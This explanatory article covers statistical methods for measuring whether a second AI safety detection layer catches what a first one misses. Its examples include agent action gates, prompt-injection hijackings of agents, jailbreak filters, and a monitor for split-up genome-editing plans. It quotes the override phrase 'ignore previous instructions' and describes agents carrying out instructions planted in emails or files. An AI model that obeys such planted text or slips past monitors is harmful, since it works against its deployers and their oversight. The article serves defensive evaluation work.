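# Measuring whether a second detection layer catches what the first one misses

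## What a test of two detection layers counts

Defence in depth is the practice of guarding a system with several protections, so that the system stays safe when one of them fails. The standard example is a nuclear power plant, which needs reliable normal operation but also surveillance and emergency plans in case normal operation breaks down. AI developers have adopted the idea, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety. Many of the protections around an AI system are detectors, and a *layer* is one such detector, such as a filter on users' prompts, a guard model that sorts text into safe and unsafe, or a check on the actions an agent is about to take. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends input and output filters only as part of a larger set of protections, since attackers can often get past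 a text filter by disguising a request or phrasing it indirectly. A second layer is worth adding if it catches a good share of what the first one lets through, which a test can determine by counting.

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools. One tool call can delete a production database, so operators place gates in front of the agent to check each proposed action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a stack of such gates on 1,119 written-out actions. One layer, the rule layer, is a list of 174 text patterns that software matches against the wording of the action. The others are LLM judges, chat models that receive the same wording and are instructed to rate the action's risk and return a verdict. The rule layer and the judge that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus models make a convenient pair because they work so differently.

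Testing the two layers together requires cases whose correct answers are already known. The *harmful set* contains the cases a layer should flag, which in Yang's test are the 560 actions labeled "block". The *harmless set* contains the cases a layer should let through, which are the 379 actions labeled "allow". Another 180 actions are labeled "warn" and belong to neither set. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of the harmful set that a layer flags. The rule layer flagged 485 of the 560 harmful actions, a TPR of 86.6%, and the judge flagged 501, or 89.5%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of the harmless set that a layer flags. The judge flagged 16 of the 379 harmless actions, an FPR of 4.2%.

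A test of two layers also has to define what counts as a flag. Yang's layers could return allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the action to a human. The TPRs above count a review as a flag. The choice hardly matters for this pair, because the rule layer returned "review" on only 3 harmful actions and the Opus judge on 2. It matters much more for another judge in the same test, which ran on GPT-5.5. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful set if a review counts as a flag, and 9.8% if it does not.

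A TPR is of little use without results from the harmless set. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired 417 harmful prompts with 417 harmless ones on the same topics. LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, flagged 96% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, another Meta filter, flagged every prompt in both sets.

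### Four counts for each set

For any case, both layers flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The counts of cases in these four groups are the *detection quadrants*. For Yang's pair, they follow from three totals: the rule layer missed 75 harmful actions, the judge missed 59, and both missed 7.

| Harmful set (560 actions) | Judge flags | Judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
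| **Rule layer flags** | 433 | 52 | 485 |
| **Rule layer misses** | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| **Total** | 501 | 59 | 560 |

If the rule layer comes first, the 68 actions in the lower left are the judge's *added catches*, the harmful actions that only the second layer flags. The *conditional catch rate* is the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer catches, here 68 of 75, or 90.7%. Both figures depend on the order. If the judge comes first, the rule layer adds 52 catches out of 59 misses, or 88.1%. The number of actions that neither layer flags is 7 in either order.

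An operator needs a rule for combining the two layers' verdicts. Under the *either-layer rule*, the system flags a case if at least one layer flags it. Under the *both-layers rule*, it flags a case only if both do. Medicine has the same two rules for pairs of diagnostic tests, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists their nicknames, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". Yang's pair catches 553 of the 560 harmful actions under the either-layer rule, a combined TPR of 98.8%. Under the both-layers rule it catches 433, or 77.3%, which is worse than either layer alone. Most security stacks use the either-layer rule, and unqualified "combined TPR" and "combined FPR" refer to it.

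The set of harmless actions needs its own table. Suppose a first layer flags 20 of 1,000 harmless actions and a second layer flags 30, including 10 that the first layer also flagged.

| Harmless set (1,000 invented actions) | Second layer flags | Second layer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First layer flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **First layer passes** | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

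The separate FPRs are 2% and 3%. The combined FPR is 4% under the either-layer rule, because 40 harmless actions set off at least one alarm, and it would be 1% under the both-layers rule. With the either-layer rule, a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, so a defender wants the layers to miss different harmful actions. A harmless action is stopped if any layer fires, so the defender also wants the false alarms to fall on the same harmless actions. Layers that meet one of these aims may not meet the other, so counts from harmful actions cannot replace counts from harmless ones. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* sets up the medical problem the same way, with four probabilities for people who have the disease and another four for people who do not.

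### What two separate rates leave open

Reports on detectors usually give one TPR and one FPR per layer. These correspond to the totals at the edges of the tables, which many different sets of inner counts can produce.

If a first layer catches 80 of 100 harmful cases and a second layer catches 70, their combined TPR can be anything from 80% to 100%. It reaches 100% when the second layer catches all 20 cases that the first layer missed. If all 70 of the second layer's catches are among the 80 that the first layer caught, the combined TPR stays at 80%, and the second layer adds nothing despite its own TPR of 70%. In general, the combined TPR is at least the higher of the two TPRs and at most their sum, capped at 100%.

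The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If two layers have FPRs of 2% and 3%, their combined FPR under the either-layer rule is 3% if every case that sets off the first layer also sets off the second, and 5% if no case sets off both. The rate under the either-layer rule plus the rate under the both-layers rule always equals the sum of the two separate rates, so anyone who knows the separate rates and how often both layers fire can work out the rest.

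Yang's data show how much that count can matter. The Opus judge missed 59 harmful actions, as did a judge on the smaller Claude Haiku model, and the rule layer missed 75. An operator who started with the Opus judge and chose the second layer by its TPR would therefore have added the Haiku judge. That pair would have let 29 harmful actions through, while the Opus judge and the rule layer together would have let through 7.

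### The product argument

The usual argument for layering relies on an assumed count of the attacks that get past both layers. If one layer misses 20% of all attacks and another misses 30%, people assume that 20% of 30%, or 6%, will get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with three layers and made-up rates. The model refuses 60% of user commands meant to override its instructions, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so the share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6.0%, compared with 40% for the model alone.

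Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if the misses are statistically independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) sets the same condition for multiplying the failure probabilities of safety barriers around a particle accelerator, and notes that having several barriers does not make their failures independent. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies estimated bypass probabilities but warns that layers which all rely on the meaning of the text may fail on the same attack.

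For two layers, the argument is a claim about one cell of the harmful table, the cell for cases that neither layer flags. The *independence benchmark* is the joint miss rate that multiplication predicts, the product of the two miss rates. It gives a measured count something to stand against. The benchmark for the layers with TPRs of 80% and 70% is 6%, which corresponds to a combined TPR of 94%. The same calculation on the harmless set, with FPRs of 2% and 3%, puts the combined FPR at 4.94%. (In the example of Darapaneni and colleagues, two filters together block 4.9% of legitimate requests, so the price of layering is in their arithmetic as well.)

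| Separate rates | Combined, either-layer rule | With independence | Combined, both-layers rule | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPRs of 80% and 70% | 80% to 100% | 94% | 50% to 70% | 56% |
| FPRs of 2% and 3% | 3% to 5% | 4.94% | 0% to 2% | 0.06% |

The benchmark matches Yang's measurements well for one pair of layers but poorly for another. For the rule layer and the Opus judge, it predicts about 8 joint misses among the 560 harmful actions, and the count was 7, though chance could have moved such a small count by a few either way. For the Opus and Haiku judges, it predicts about 6, and the count was 29. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for that gap. It is more likely that cases that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for another.

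Independence also means that the second layer's conditional catch rate, the share of the first layer's misses that it catches, equals its TPR on the whole harmful set. The Opus judge comes close to this behind the rule layer, with a conditional catch rate of 90.7% and a TPR of 89.5%. The Haiku judge has the same TPR, but it caught 30 of the Opus judge's 59 misses, about half. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this as the general pattern when two tests tend to agree more often than chance would produce: the second test is less sensitive among the people the first one cleared, who are the people it is meant to check.

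Medical researchers have long assumed that tests are independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they commonly do so because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another.

### Every layer on every case

The inner counts can be obtained only if both layers have judged the same cases. Two separate evaluations give at best the table's row and column totals. Often they do not give even those, because a layer's TPR also depends on the cases it is tested on. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the three collections that make up the harmful set, one of which had been used to tune it. It missed 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud services and other matters that its patterns do not target. Multiplying the 6% by a judge's miss rate from another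 study would therefore not give the miss rate of any stack on any set of cases.

Even a shared set of cases doesn't show how much two layers overlap if the pipeline stops at the first alarm. Most live pipelines do stop there, because a blocked action doesn't need a second check. If Yang's pair had run that way, the test would have produced only three counts: 485 actions that the rule layer stopped, 68 that the judge stopped, and 7 that got through. These counts would give the correct combined TPR and conditional catch rate, but they wouldn't divide the 485 into the 433 actions that the judge would also have flagged and the 52 that it would have missed. The judge's own TPR could be anywhere from 12% to 99%, so an operator could not tell what would happen without the rule layer, or whether the independence benchmark held.

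*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) gives such a breakdown for five multi-level detectors, reporting the share of test samples on which each level made the final decision and how many of those decisions were right. It doesn't show how a later level would have judged the samples that an earlier one settled. Fanshawe and colleagues call a design conditional testing if the first result decides who gets the second test, and parallel testing if everybody gets both. They warn that estimates from conditional testing are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for the design.

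The remedy is to run the second layer even on cases the first has flagged, and to record its verdict without acting on it. Xin and colleagues did this with filters on both sides of a model, dividing the detections on each side by the full number of harmful prompts. In one run, they attacked Mistral-7B with AutoDAN, a method that evolves prompts to get around a model's refusals, and used LlamaGuard as both the input and the output filter. The input filter flagged 67% of the cases, the output filter flagged 81%, and 13% got past both. The output filter therefore caught 20 of the 33 percentage points that the input filter missed, a conditional catch rate of about 61%. If checking had stopped at the first alarm, they could have calculated the 61% but not the 81%. If the two filters had missed cases independently, about 6% would have got past both, less than half of what actually did.

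A test of layers that examine different things also needs a shared definition of a harmful case. The AutoDAN attack succeeded 98% of the time on Mistral-7B, so the output filter should have flagged nearly every output. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded only 17% of the time. The outputs that a filter doesn't flag there are often harmless refusals, and counting them as misses would understate the filter's accuracy.

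In a test, the extra run costs little. OpenAI's o3 model, the most expensive filter in the comparison by Xin and colleagues, cost just under one cent per sample, or about four dollars for all 417. Reporting separate and joint figures together also helps readers spot errors, because each filter's own rate limits what the combined rate can be. In the same results, for an attack called PAIR on GPT-4o, PromptGuard is listed as flagging 99% of the inputs, yet 29% of the cases are listed as getting past both filters, when at most 1% could have.

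## A permission gate and a later file check, tested on sixty agent hijackings

Yang's rule layer and judges all check the wording of a proposed action. Nous, a safety system for AI agents that its developers described in April 2026, has two layers that check different evidence. The *gate* checks each action the agent proposes, using fixed logical rules about tools and commands and a separate check of the action's meaning. The *verifier* runs later and checks file contents and the sequence of the agent's tool calls, using fixed rules that always give the same verdict on the same evidence.

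The developers tested Nous on Owner-Harm, their own benchmark for agents that damage whoever deployed them, for example by leaking a company's credentials. It has 450 scenarios, 300 harmful and 150 harmless. The harmful scenarios fall into eight categories, including hijacking, which has 60. In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, and the agent carries them out. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way of telling instructions from data.

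For this category, the developers published all four counts.

| Hijackings (60 harmful cases) | Verifier flags | Verifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate flags** | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| **Gate misses** | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| **Total** | 45 | 15 | 60 |

### From the counts to the rates

The gate flagged 15 + 11 = 26 of the 60 hijackings, a TPR of 43.3%. The verifier flagged 15 + 30 = 45, or 75.0%. At least one of them flagged 15 + 11 + 30 = 56, a combined TPR of 93.3%. Of the 34 hijackings the gate missed, the verifier caught 30 (the lower left cell), a conditional catch rate of 88.2%.

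The conditional catch rate is higher than the verifier's TPR on the whole category. Among the hijackings that the gate flagged, the verifier caught 15 of 26, or 57.7%. It therefore did better on the hijackings the gate missed, whereas Yang's two Claude judges showed the opposite pattern.

Joint misses show the same result. The gate missed 34 of the 60 cases and the verifier missed 15. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 14.2% of the cases (34/60 × 15/60), or 8.5, but the actual count was 4. Because the row and column totals are fixed, the other three counts must also differ from their expected values by 4.5. Under independence, the expected counts are 19.5 cases flagged by both layers (actual 15), 6.5 by the gate only (actual 11) and 25.5 by the verifier only (actual 30).

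Statisticians express this gap as a *covariance*, the observed joint rate minus the product of the separate rates. The documentation for *rsu.dxtest*, an epiR software function for combining diagnostic tests, gives an example of two tests with sensitivities of 0.784 and 0.926. Both tests were positive in 0.761 of the diseased group, while multiplying the sensitivities predicts 0.726, so the covariance is 0.035. For the gate and the verifier, the joint miss rate gives a covariance of 4/60 − 0.142, or −0.075. Joint catches give the same covariance, because both counts are 4.5 cases below what multiplication predicts.

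### Phi, the odds ratio and the joint miss rate

A covariance is hard to compare across pairs of layers, because its possible size depends on the layers' miss rates. The *phi coefficient* rescales it into a correlation between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the formula for a two-by-two table:

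phi = (both × neither − first only × second only) / √(product of the four row and column totals)

For the hijackings, the numerator is 15 × 4 − 11 × 30 = −270. The denominator is √(26 × 34 × 45 × 15), or about 772.5, so phi is about −0.35.

The same coefficient connects the two miss rates to the joint miss rate. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)), and phi is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Multiplying back and adding the independence benchmark gives an identity, in which m1 and m2 are the two layers' miss rates:

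joint miss rate = m1·m2 + phi·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Here m1 is 0.567 and m2 is 0.25, so the first term is 0.1417. The square root is 0.2146, and multiplying it by −0.3495 gives −0.0750. The sum is 0.0667, which is 4/60, as it should be. The identity holds exactly for any table of this kind because it only rearranges the definition of phi. The product argument leaves out the second term, which is zero only if phi is zero or one layer catches everything or nothing.

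Two layers therefore catch fewer attacks than multiplying their miss rates predicts when phi is positive, and more when it is negative. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) notes that a positive dependence between two tests' sensitivities lowers the sensitivity of the pair when a positive result on either test counts as a detection. In the hijacking table the dependence is negative, and the combined TPR is 93.3%, compared with 85.8% under independence.

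The *odds ratio* also measures this association. Among the hijackings that the gate flagged, the verifier caught 15 and missed 11, so the odds of a catch were 15 to 11, or about 1.4. Among those that the gate missed, the odds were 30 to 4, or 7.5. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.18, which means that the verifier's odds of a catch were 5.5 times as high on hijackings that the gate had missed. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the verifier's odds were the same whether or not the gate had flagged the hijacking.

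### Why added catches matter more than phi

These measures answer different questions, and only some of them are questions that someone deciding whether to install a verifier would ask.

| Measure | Hijackings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's TPR | 75.0% | How much would the verifier catch alone? |
| Added catches | 30 of 60 | How many more attacks does the system catch with it? |
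| Conditional catch rate | 88.2% | What share of the gate's misses does it catch? |
| Joint misses | 4 of 60 | How many attacks still get through? |
| Phi | −0.35 | Do the two layers tend to miss the same cases? |
| Odds ratio | 0.18 | How do the odds of a verifier catch differ between gate catches and gate misses? |

Phi helps explain a result and check whether an estimate that assumes independence is too optimistic, but it is a poor guide for choosing a layer. Suppose the gate's operator could choose between the verifier and two hypothetical layers, one narrow and one broad. The narrow layer flags only 8 of the 60 hijackings, all of which the gate misses. The broad layer flags 58, including everything the gate flags.

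| Second layer behind the gate | TPR | Phi | Added catches | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 75.0% | −0.35 | 30 | 4 |
| Narrow layer (invented) | 13.3% | −0.34 | 8 | 26 |
| Broad layer (invented) | 96.7% | +0.16 | 32 | 2 |

The narrow layer has almost the same phi as the verifier but leaves more than six times as many hijackings undetected. The broad layer has the worst phi of the three but the fewest joint misses. The odds ratio ranks the layers no better. It is 0 for the narrow layer, the most favorable value possible, and infinite for the broad layer, because the broad layer misses none of the hijackings that the gate catches.

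Phi doesn't measure how good the layers are. It stays the same if every catch in the table becomes a miss and every miss a catch. After that swap, 4 of the hijacking cases would set off both layers and 15 would set off neither. The combined TPR would fall from 93.3% to 75%, but phi would still be −0.35. Kuncheva and Whitaker, who compared ten measures of classifier diversity, warn that such measures shouldn't replace an estimate of the team's accuracy. Their experiments left them doubtful that the measures help much in building real ensembles. One of the ten, the double fault, is the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. They regard it as clearly related to the team's accuracy, and on a harmful set it is the joint miss rate.

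A more recent study of language models, Kim's (2026) *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, reached a similar conclusion. Kim tested 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and formed every possible group of two to four models. One measure Kim audited was the share of questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong. Across groups of three, it had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so it mostly measured how weak the models were. After Kim adjusted for the models' accuracy, groups with more shared errors still gained less from voting, but the size of the effect depended on the setup.

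Kim also found that in every group of models, another member correctly answered some questions that the best model got wrong. Yet a majority vote among three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of groups. With two detection layers, the either-layer rule avoids this problem on the harmful set because one correct alarm is enough.

Because the verifier runs after the gate, some of its added catches may come only after the agent has acted. The four counts show only whether attacks were detected, so a deployer would also need to know how many of the 30 attacks the verifier found in time to stop.

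### One category out of eight

The Nous developers present the hijacking counts as direct evidence that the layers complement each other. Their explanation is that some hijackings contain blatant instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions", which the gate recognizes before the verifier has any file to inspect. In others, the instruction sits in a file or message and leads to an action that looks reasonable in itself. The gate lets that action pass, and the verifier finds traces of the injection in the file. (If this is right, some of the verifier's 15 misses are a matter of timing, and it might catch more of these attacks if the gate weren't there.)

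Across all 300 harmful cases in the benchmark, the gate caught 226 and the two layers together caught 256. All 30 additional catches were hijackings, so the verifier added nothing in the other seven categories.

| Harmful cases | Number | Gate catches | Gate misses | Added by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 60 | 26 | 34 | 30 |
| Other seven categories | 240 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 226 | 74 | 30 |

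The conditional catch rate for the whole benchmark is 30/74, or 40.5%. This figure averages a rate of 88.2% for hijackings with 0% for everything else, and no category is known to have a rate near it. The verifier's value therefore depends on how common hijackings are. They make up a fifth of the harmful set, and at that share the verifier would add 100 catches per 1,000 attacks. If hijackings were 5% of the attacks a deployer faced, it would add 25. On this evidence, an operator mainly concerned about other kinds of harm would have no reason to install it.

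Phi for the whole benchmark can't be calculated, because the developers don't report how many of the gate's 200 catches in the other categories the verifier would also have flagged. Phi is about −0.41 if the verifier would have flagged none of them, and about +0.61 if it would have flagged all 200. In both cases, the verifier adds 30 catches and 44 attacks get past both layers. So the published figures are enough to determine how much the verifier contributes on this harmful set, but not whether the two layers tend to miss the same cases.

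Differences between categories can also create a correlation by themselves. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) analyzes two medical tests whose sensitivities both vary with an unrecorded patient trait. If the trait divides patients into two groups, the covariance between the tests depends on the product of the changes in their sensitivities from one group to the other.

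As an invented example, suppose two kinds of attack are equally common, and each of two layers catches 90% of one kind and 30% of the other, with independent misses within each kind. Each layer misses 40% of attacks overall, so the independence benchmark is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If both layers are weak on the same kind, the joint miss rate is the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.7 × 0.7, or 25%. If they are weak on different kinds, it is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. The joint miss rate differs even though each layer's own miss rate is the same in both cases.

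The developers describe blatant instructions as easy for the gate to catch and hidden ones as easy for the verifier, which fits the favorable situation. But a different mix of blatant and hidden instructions would change phi and the conditional catch rate even if neither layer changed, so a deployer can't assume either figure will be the same for real attacks as on the benchmark.

### Who wrote the cases

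The developers wrote the Owner-Harm scenarios after several rounds of optimizing Nous. One developer labeled all 450 scenarios, and nobody else labeled any to check for disagreement. The developers say the results are diagnostic and don't validate the system. Their familiarity with Nous is an especially serious concern for the verifier, whose rules look for specific patterns. An author who knows those patterns can easily write attacks that contain them, even without meaning to. The four hijackings that got past both layers involved SQL files and SSH keys, which the verifier's rules didn't yet cover.

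The category figures also depend on the labels, and the developers acknowledge that some scenarios could belong to more than one category. Moving a scenario out of the hijacking category could change the 88.2% without changing the total of 30 added catches.

The developers don't break the harmless cases into quadrants. They report that the gate flagged 5 of the 150 and that the FPR was still 3.3% with the verifier added. Under the either-layer rule, this means the verifier flagged none of the 145 cases that the gate let through. It could have flagged anywhere from none to all of the other 5, so its own FPR on this set was between 0% and 3.3%. Adding the verifier therefore caught more hijackings without raising more false alarms, although the developers also wrote the harmless cases.

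### The verifier on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a harder test because its attacks come from people who had no part in designing Nous. It simulates four work settings for an agent: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 *injection tasks*, each of which is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing the user tasks with the injection tasks in each setting gives 629 security cases. The Nous developers fed their system the tool calls that would carry out each of the 27 injection tasks.

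Nous caught 4 of the 27, or 14.8%. The gate's fixed rules caught 1 and its semantic check caught 3. The verifier added none, so its conditional catch rate was 0 of 23. At the 88.2% rate from the developers' own hijackings, it would have caught about 20. The two rates are far apart, even allowing for the uncertainty in such small samples.

The AgentDojo test may have put the verifier at a disadvantage, because the verifier looks for signs of an injection in files and sequences of steps, and a replay of the attacker's tool calls may contain few such signs. In that case, the verifier's rules would not be to blame for its result on that test, but the 30 added catches would have depended on evidence that the Owner-Harm scenarios happened to contain. A deployer would have to check whether hijackings of its own agents leave such evidence.

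The gate failed because its fixed rules target system commands and suspicious file paths, while AgentDojo's agents send money and emails. The developers had derived the rules from AgentHarm, a benchmark of criminal requests to agents, where Nous caught every harmful case without a false alarm. Without the user's request, the gate can't distinguish a payment to an attacker's account from any other payment. But when the developers added the request to the gate's input as plain text, Nous caught only about 8% of the attacks in a pilot with 12 tasks.

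The developers compare their 14.8% with a defense from the AgentDojo paper called the tool filter, which makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. They credit the tool filter with about 14.8% safety on the banking tasks, which is hard to reconcile with what Debenedetti and colleagues report. In their test of the tool filter on GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of the 629 security cases, or about 47. Banking accounts for 144 of those cases (16 user tasks times 9 injection tasks), so if only 14.8% had been safe, about 123 attacks would have succeeded there alone. The tool filter's figure is also the share of attacks that failed, whereas the Nous figure is the share that a layer flagged.

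The comparison with qwen-turbo, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, is more informative. The developers asked it whether each action was potentially harmful. With no special training, it flagged 16 of the 27 injection tasks. Its task was easier than Nous's because it was given a description of the attacker's goal instead of the tool call. The developers don't report which of the 16 Nous also caught. As a second layer, the model would add 12 catches if all 4 of Nous's were among the 16, and 16 if none were. Its conditional catch rate on the 23 tasks Nous missed would therefore be between 52% and 70%, compared with 0% for the verifier. The developers give no false-alarm rate for the model on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm it flagged 28 of 176 harmless cases, or 15.9%.

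## How much sixty attacks and thirty harmless cases can show

The 60 hijackings in the test of Nous are a sample of the much larger number that attackers could attempt. If its developers had written another 60 in the same way, the gate and the verifier together might have caught 53 or 58 of them instead of 56. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the observed count. If many testers each drew a fresh sample and calculated a 95% interval from it, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), the paper that describes Nous, reports an interval of 84.1% to 97.4% for the combined TPR on hijackings, calculated with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

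### The Wilson interval

If the true combined TPR is π, the share of attacks caught in samples of n varies around π with a standard deviation of √(π(1−π)/n), and about 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard deviations of π. A *score test* rejects a candidate value of π if the observed share p lies farther from it than that. With 60 attacks, a true TPR of 80% would usually give a share between 69.9% and 90.1%, so the test rejects 80% because the observed share was 93.3%. It does not reject 90%, for which the usual range is 82.4% to 97.6%.

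The Wilson interval is the set of all candidates that pass, which are those satisfying

(p − π)² ≤ z²·π(1−π)/n

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This is a quadratic inequality in π, and the interval ends where the two sides are equal. Writing x for the number of catches, so that p = x/n, the two ends are

(x + z²/2 ± z·√(x(n−x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 56 catches in 60 attacks, with z = 1.96, the denominator is 60 + 3.84, or 63.84, and the first part of the numerator is 56 + 1.92, or 57.92. The terms under the root are 56 × 4/60, or 3.73, and z²/4, or 0.96, which add up to 4.69. The square root of 4.69 is 2.17, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.25. The interval runs from (57.92 − 4.25)/63.84, or 84.1%, to (57.92 + 4.25)/63.84, or 97.4%.

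The interval extends 9.3 percentage points below the observed share but only 4.0 above it, because the observed share varies less between samples when the true TPR is close to 100%. The share's standard deviation is 4.7 points for a true TPR of 84.1% and 2.1 points for one of 97.4%.

### Why the textbook interval fails for good detectors

Most introductory textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n), which calculates the standard deviation from the observed share p instead of from each candidate. For 56 of 60 it gives 87.0% to 99.6%, so the lower end, which matters most to a defender, is about 3 points too high. With 57 catches the upper end would be 100.5%, which is impossible. With 60 catches the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

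These failures are common when a detector is good. If its true TPR is 98%, it has a 30% chance of catching all 60 attacks in a test. The textbook interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. A method's success rate is the sum of the probabilities of the counts for which its interval contains the true rate.

| True TPR, tested on 60 attacks | Textbook interval contains it | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
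|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.1% of tests | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 98% | 70.1% | 96.8% | 99.3% |
| 99.71% | 16.0% | 84.0% | 98.7% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same weakness in simulated evaluations of language models. They generated 80,000 sets of results with between 3 and 100 questions each and calculated intervals by several methods. With 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. This figure averages over true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the method does worse near the ends, where a useful detector's TPR and FPR should be.

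The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases, and they note that a large benchmark often consists of much smaller tasks that need separate treatment. Nous's 300 harmful cases, for example, include 60 hijackings, and only 34 of those got past the gate.

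### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The table also shows a weakness of the Wilson interval. When the true TPR is 99.71%, the interval contains it in only 84% of tests. A single miss in 60 puts the interval's upper end at 99.705%, just below the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only if the detector catches all 60 attacks. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% for most true rates, but it isn't guaranteed to reach 95% for all of them.

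The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, guarantees at least 95% coverage. It uses exact binomial probabilities and includes every rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, each have a probability of at least 2.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage usually can't be exactly 95% and must be higher, which makes the interval wider. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for ordinary use and prefer Wilson's interval. However, the guarantee may be worth the extra width when claiming that a layer misses almost nothing.

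A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true rates before the test. If the prior is uniform, meaning all rates are equally likely, then after x catches in n attacks the updated distribution of the true rate is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). For 56 of 60 that is Beta(57, 5), and its middle 95% runs from 84.1% to 97.3%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. A prior that favors high rates would give a narrower interval, but a skeptical reader would have to accept that prior. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for this reason.

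| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 60 caught | 87.0% to 99.6% | 84.1% to 97.4% | 83.8% to 98.2% | 84.1% to 97.3% |
| 30 of 34 caught | 77.4% to 99.1% | 73.4% to 95.3% | 72.5% to 96.7% | 73.3% to 95.2% |
| 60 of 60 caught | 100% to 100% | 94.0% to 100% | 94.0% to 100% | 94.1% to 99.96% |
| 0 of 30 flagged | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% | 0.1% to 11.2% |

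The last three columns differ by at most about 1.5 points, so avoiding the textbook formula matters far more than choosing among the alternatives. Lawrence Brown, Tony Cai and Anirban DasGupta reached a similar conclusion in a 2001 comparison. For small samples, they recommended either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one with a slightly different prior.

### Zero alarms and perfect scores

The hijacking category also has 30 harmless cases, and Nous flagged none of them. With x = 0, the Wilson formula's lower end is 0 and its upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 30 cases that is 3.84/33.84, or 11.4%. For an operator whose agents take 1,000 harmless actions a day, this result is consistent with anything from no false alarms to about 114 a day.

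Solving the formula for the number of harmless cases shows how many to plan for before a test. To lower the upper end to L, the test needs z²(1 − L)/L cases with no alarms. One alarm raises that number by about half.

| Upper limit wanted for the FPR | Harmless cases needed with no alarm | With one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 53 |
| 5% | 73 | 110 |
| 1% | 381 | 563 |
| 0.1% | 3,838 | 5,661 |

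The verifier added no false alarms on the benchmark's 150 harmless cases, which puts an upper limit of 2.5% on the rate of false alarms it adds. This limit is more useful than the one from the thirty harmless cases alone, although most of the 150 cases have nothing to do with hijacking.

A perfect score on the harmful set has the same problem in reverse. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe a system that screens AI agents' plans for editing the human genome. One layer checks each plan by itself. A second layer, the session monitor, looks at all the plans an agent has submitted and tries to recognize a dangerous project that the agent has split into innocent-looking pieces. They tested the monitor on three kinds of attack with 60 sessions each. For two of the kinds, every piece got past the first layer and the monitor caught all 60 sessions, so its conditional catch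 rate was 60 of 60 both times. (The first layer already flagged every session of the third kind, so the monitor added nothing there.)

The supplement to the paper gives a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for each of these results. It comes from the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples of 60 from the 60 observed outcomes and records how much the catch rate varies. When every observed outcome is a catch, the rate is 100% in every new sample. Ali and colleagues call the interval degenerate but wrongly describe it as a bound on the sampling error for this kind of attack. A monitor that caught 97% of such attacks would score 60 of 60 in about one test in six. The Wilson interval for 60 catches in 60 attacks has a lower end of 94.0%.

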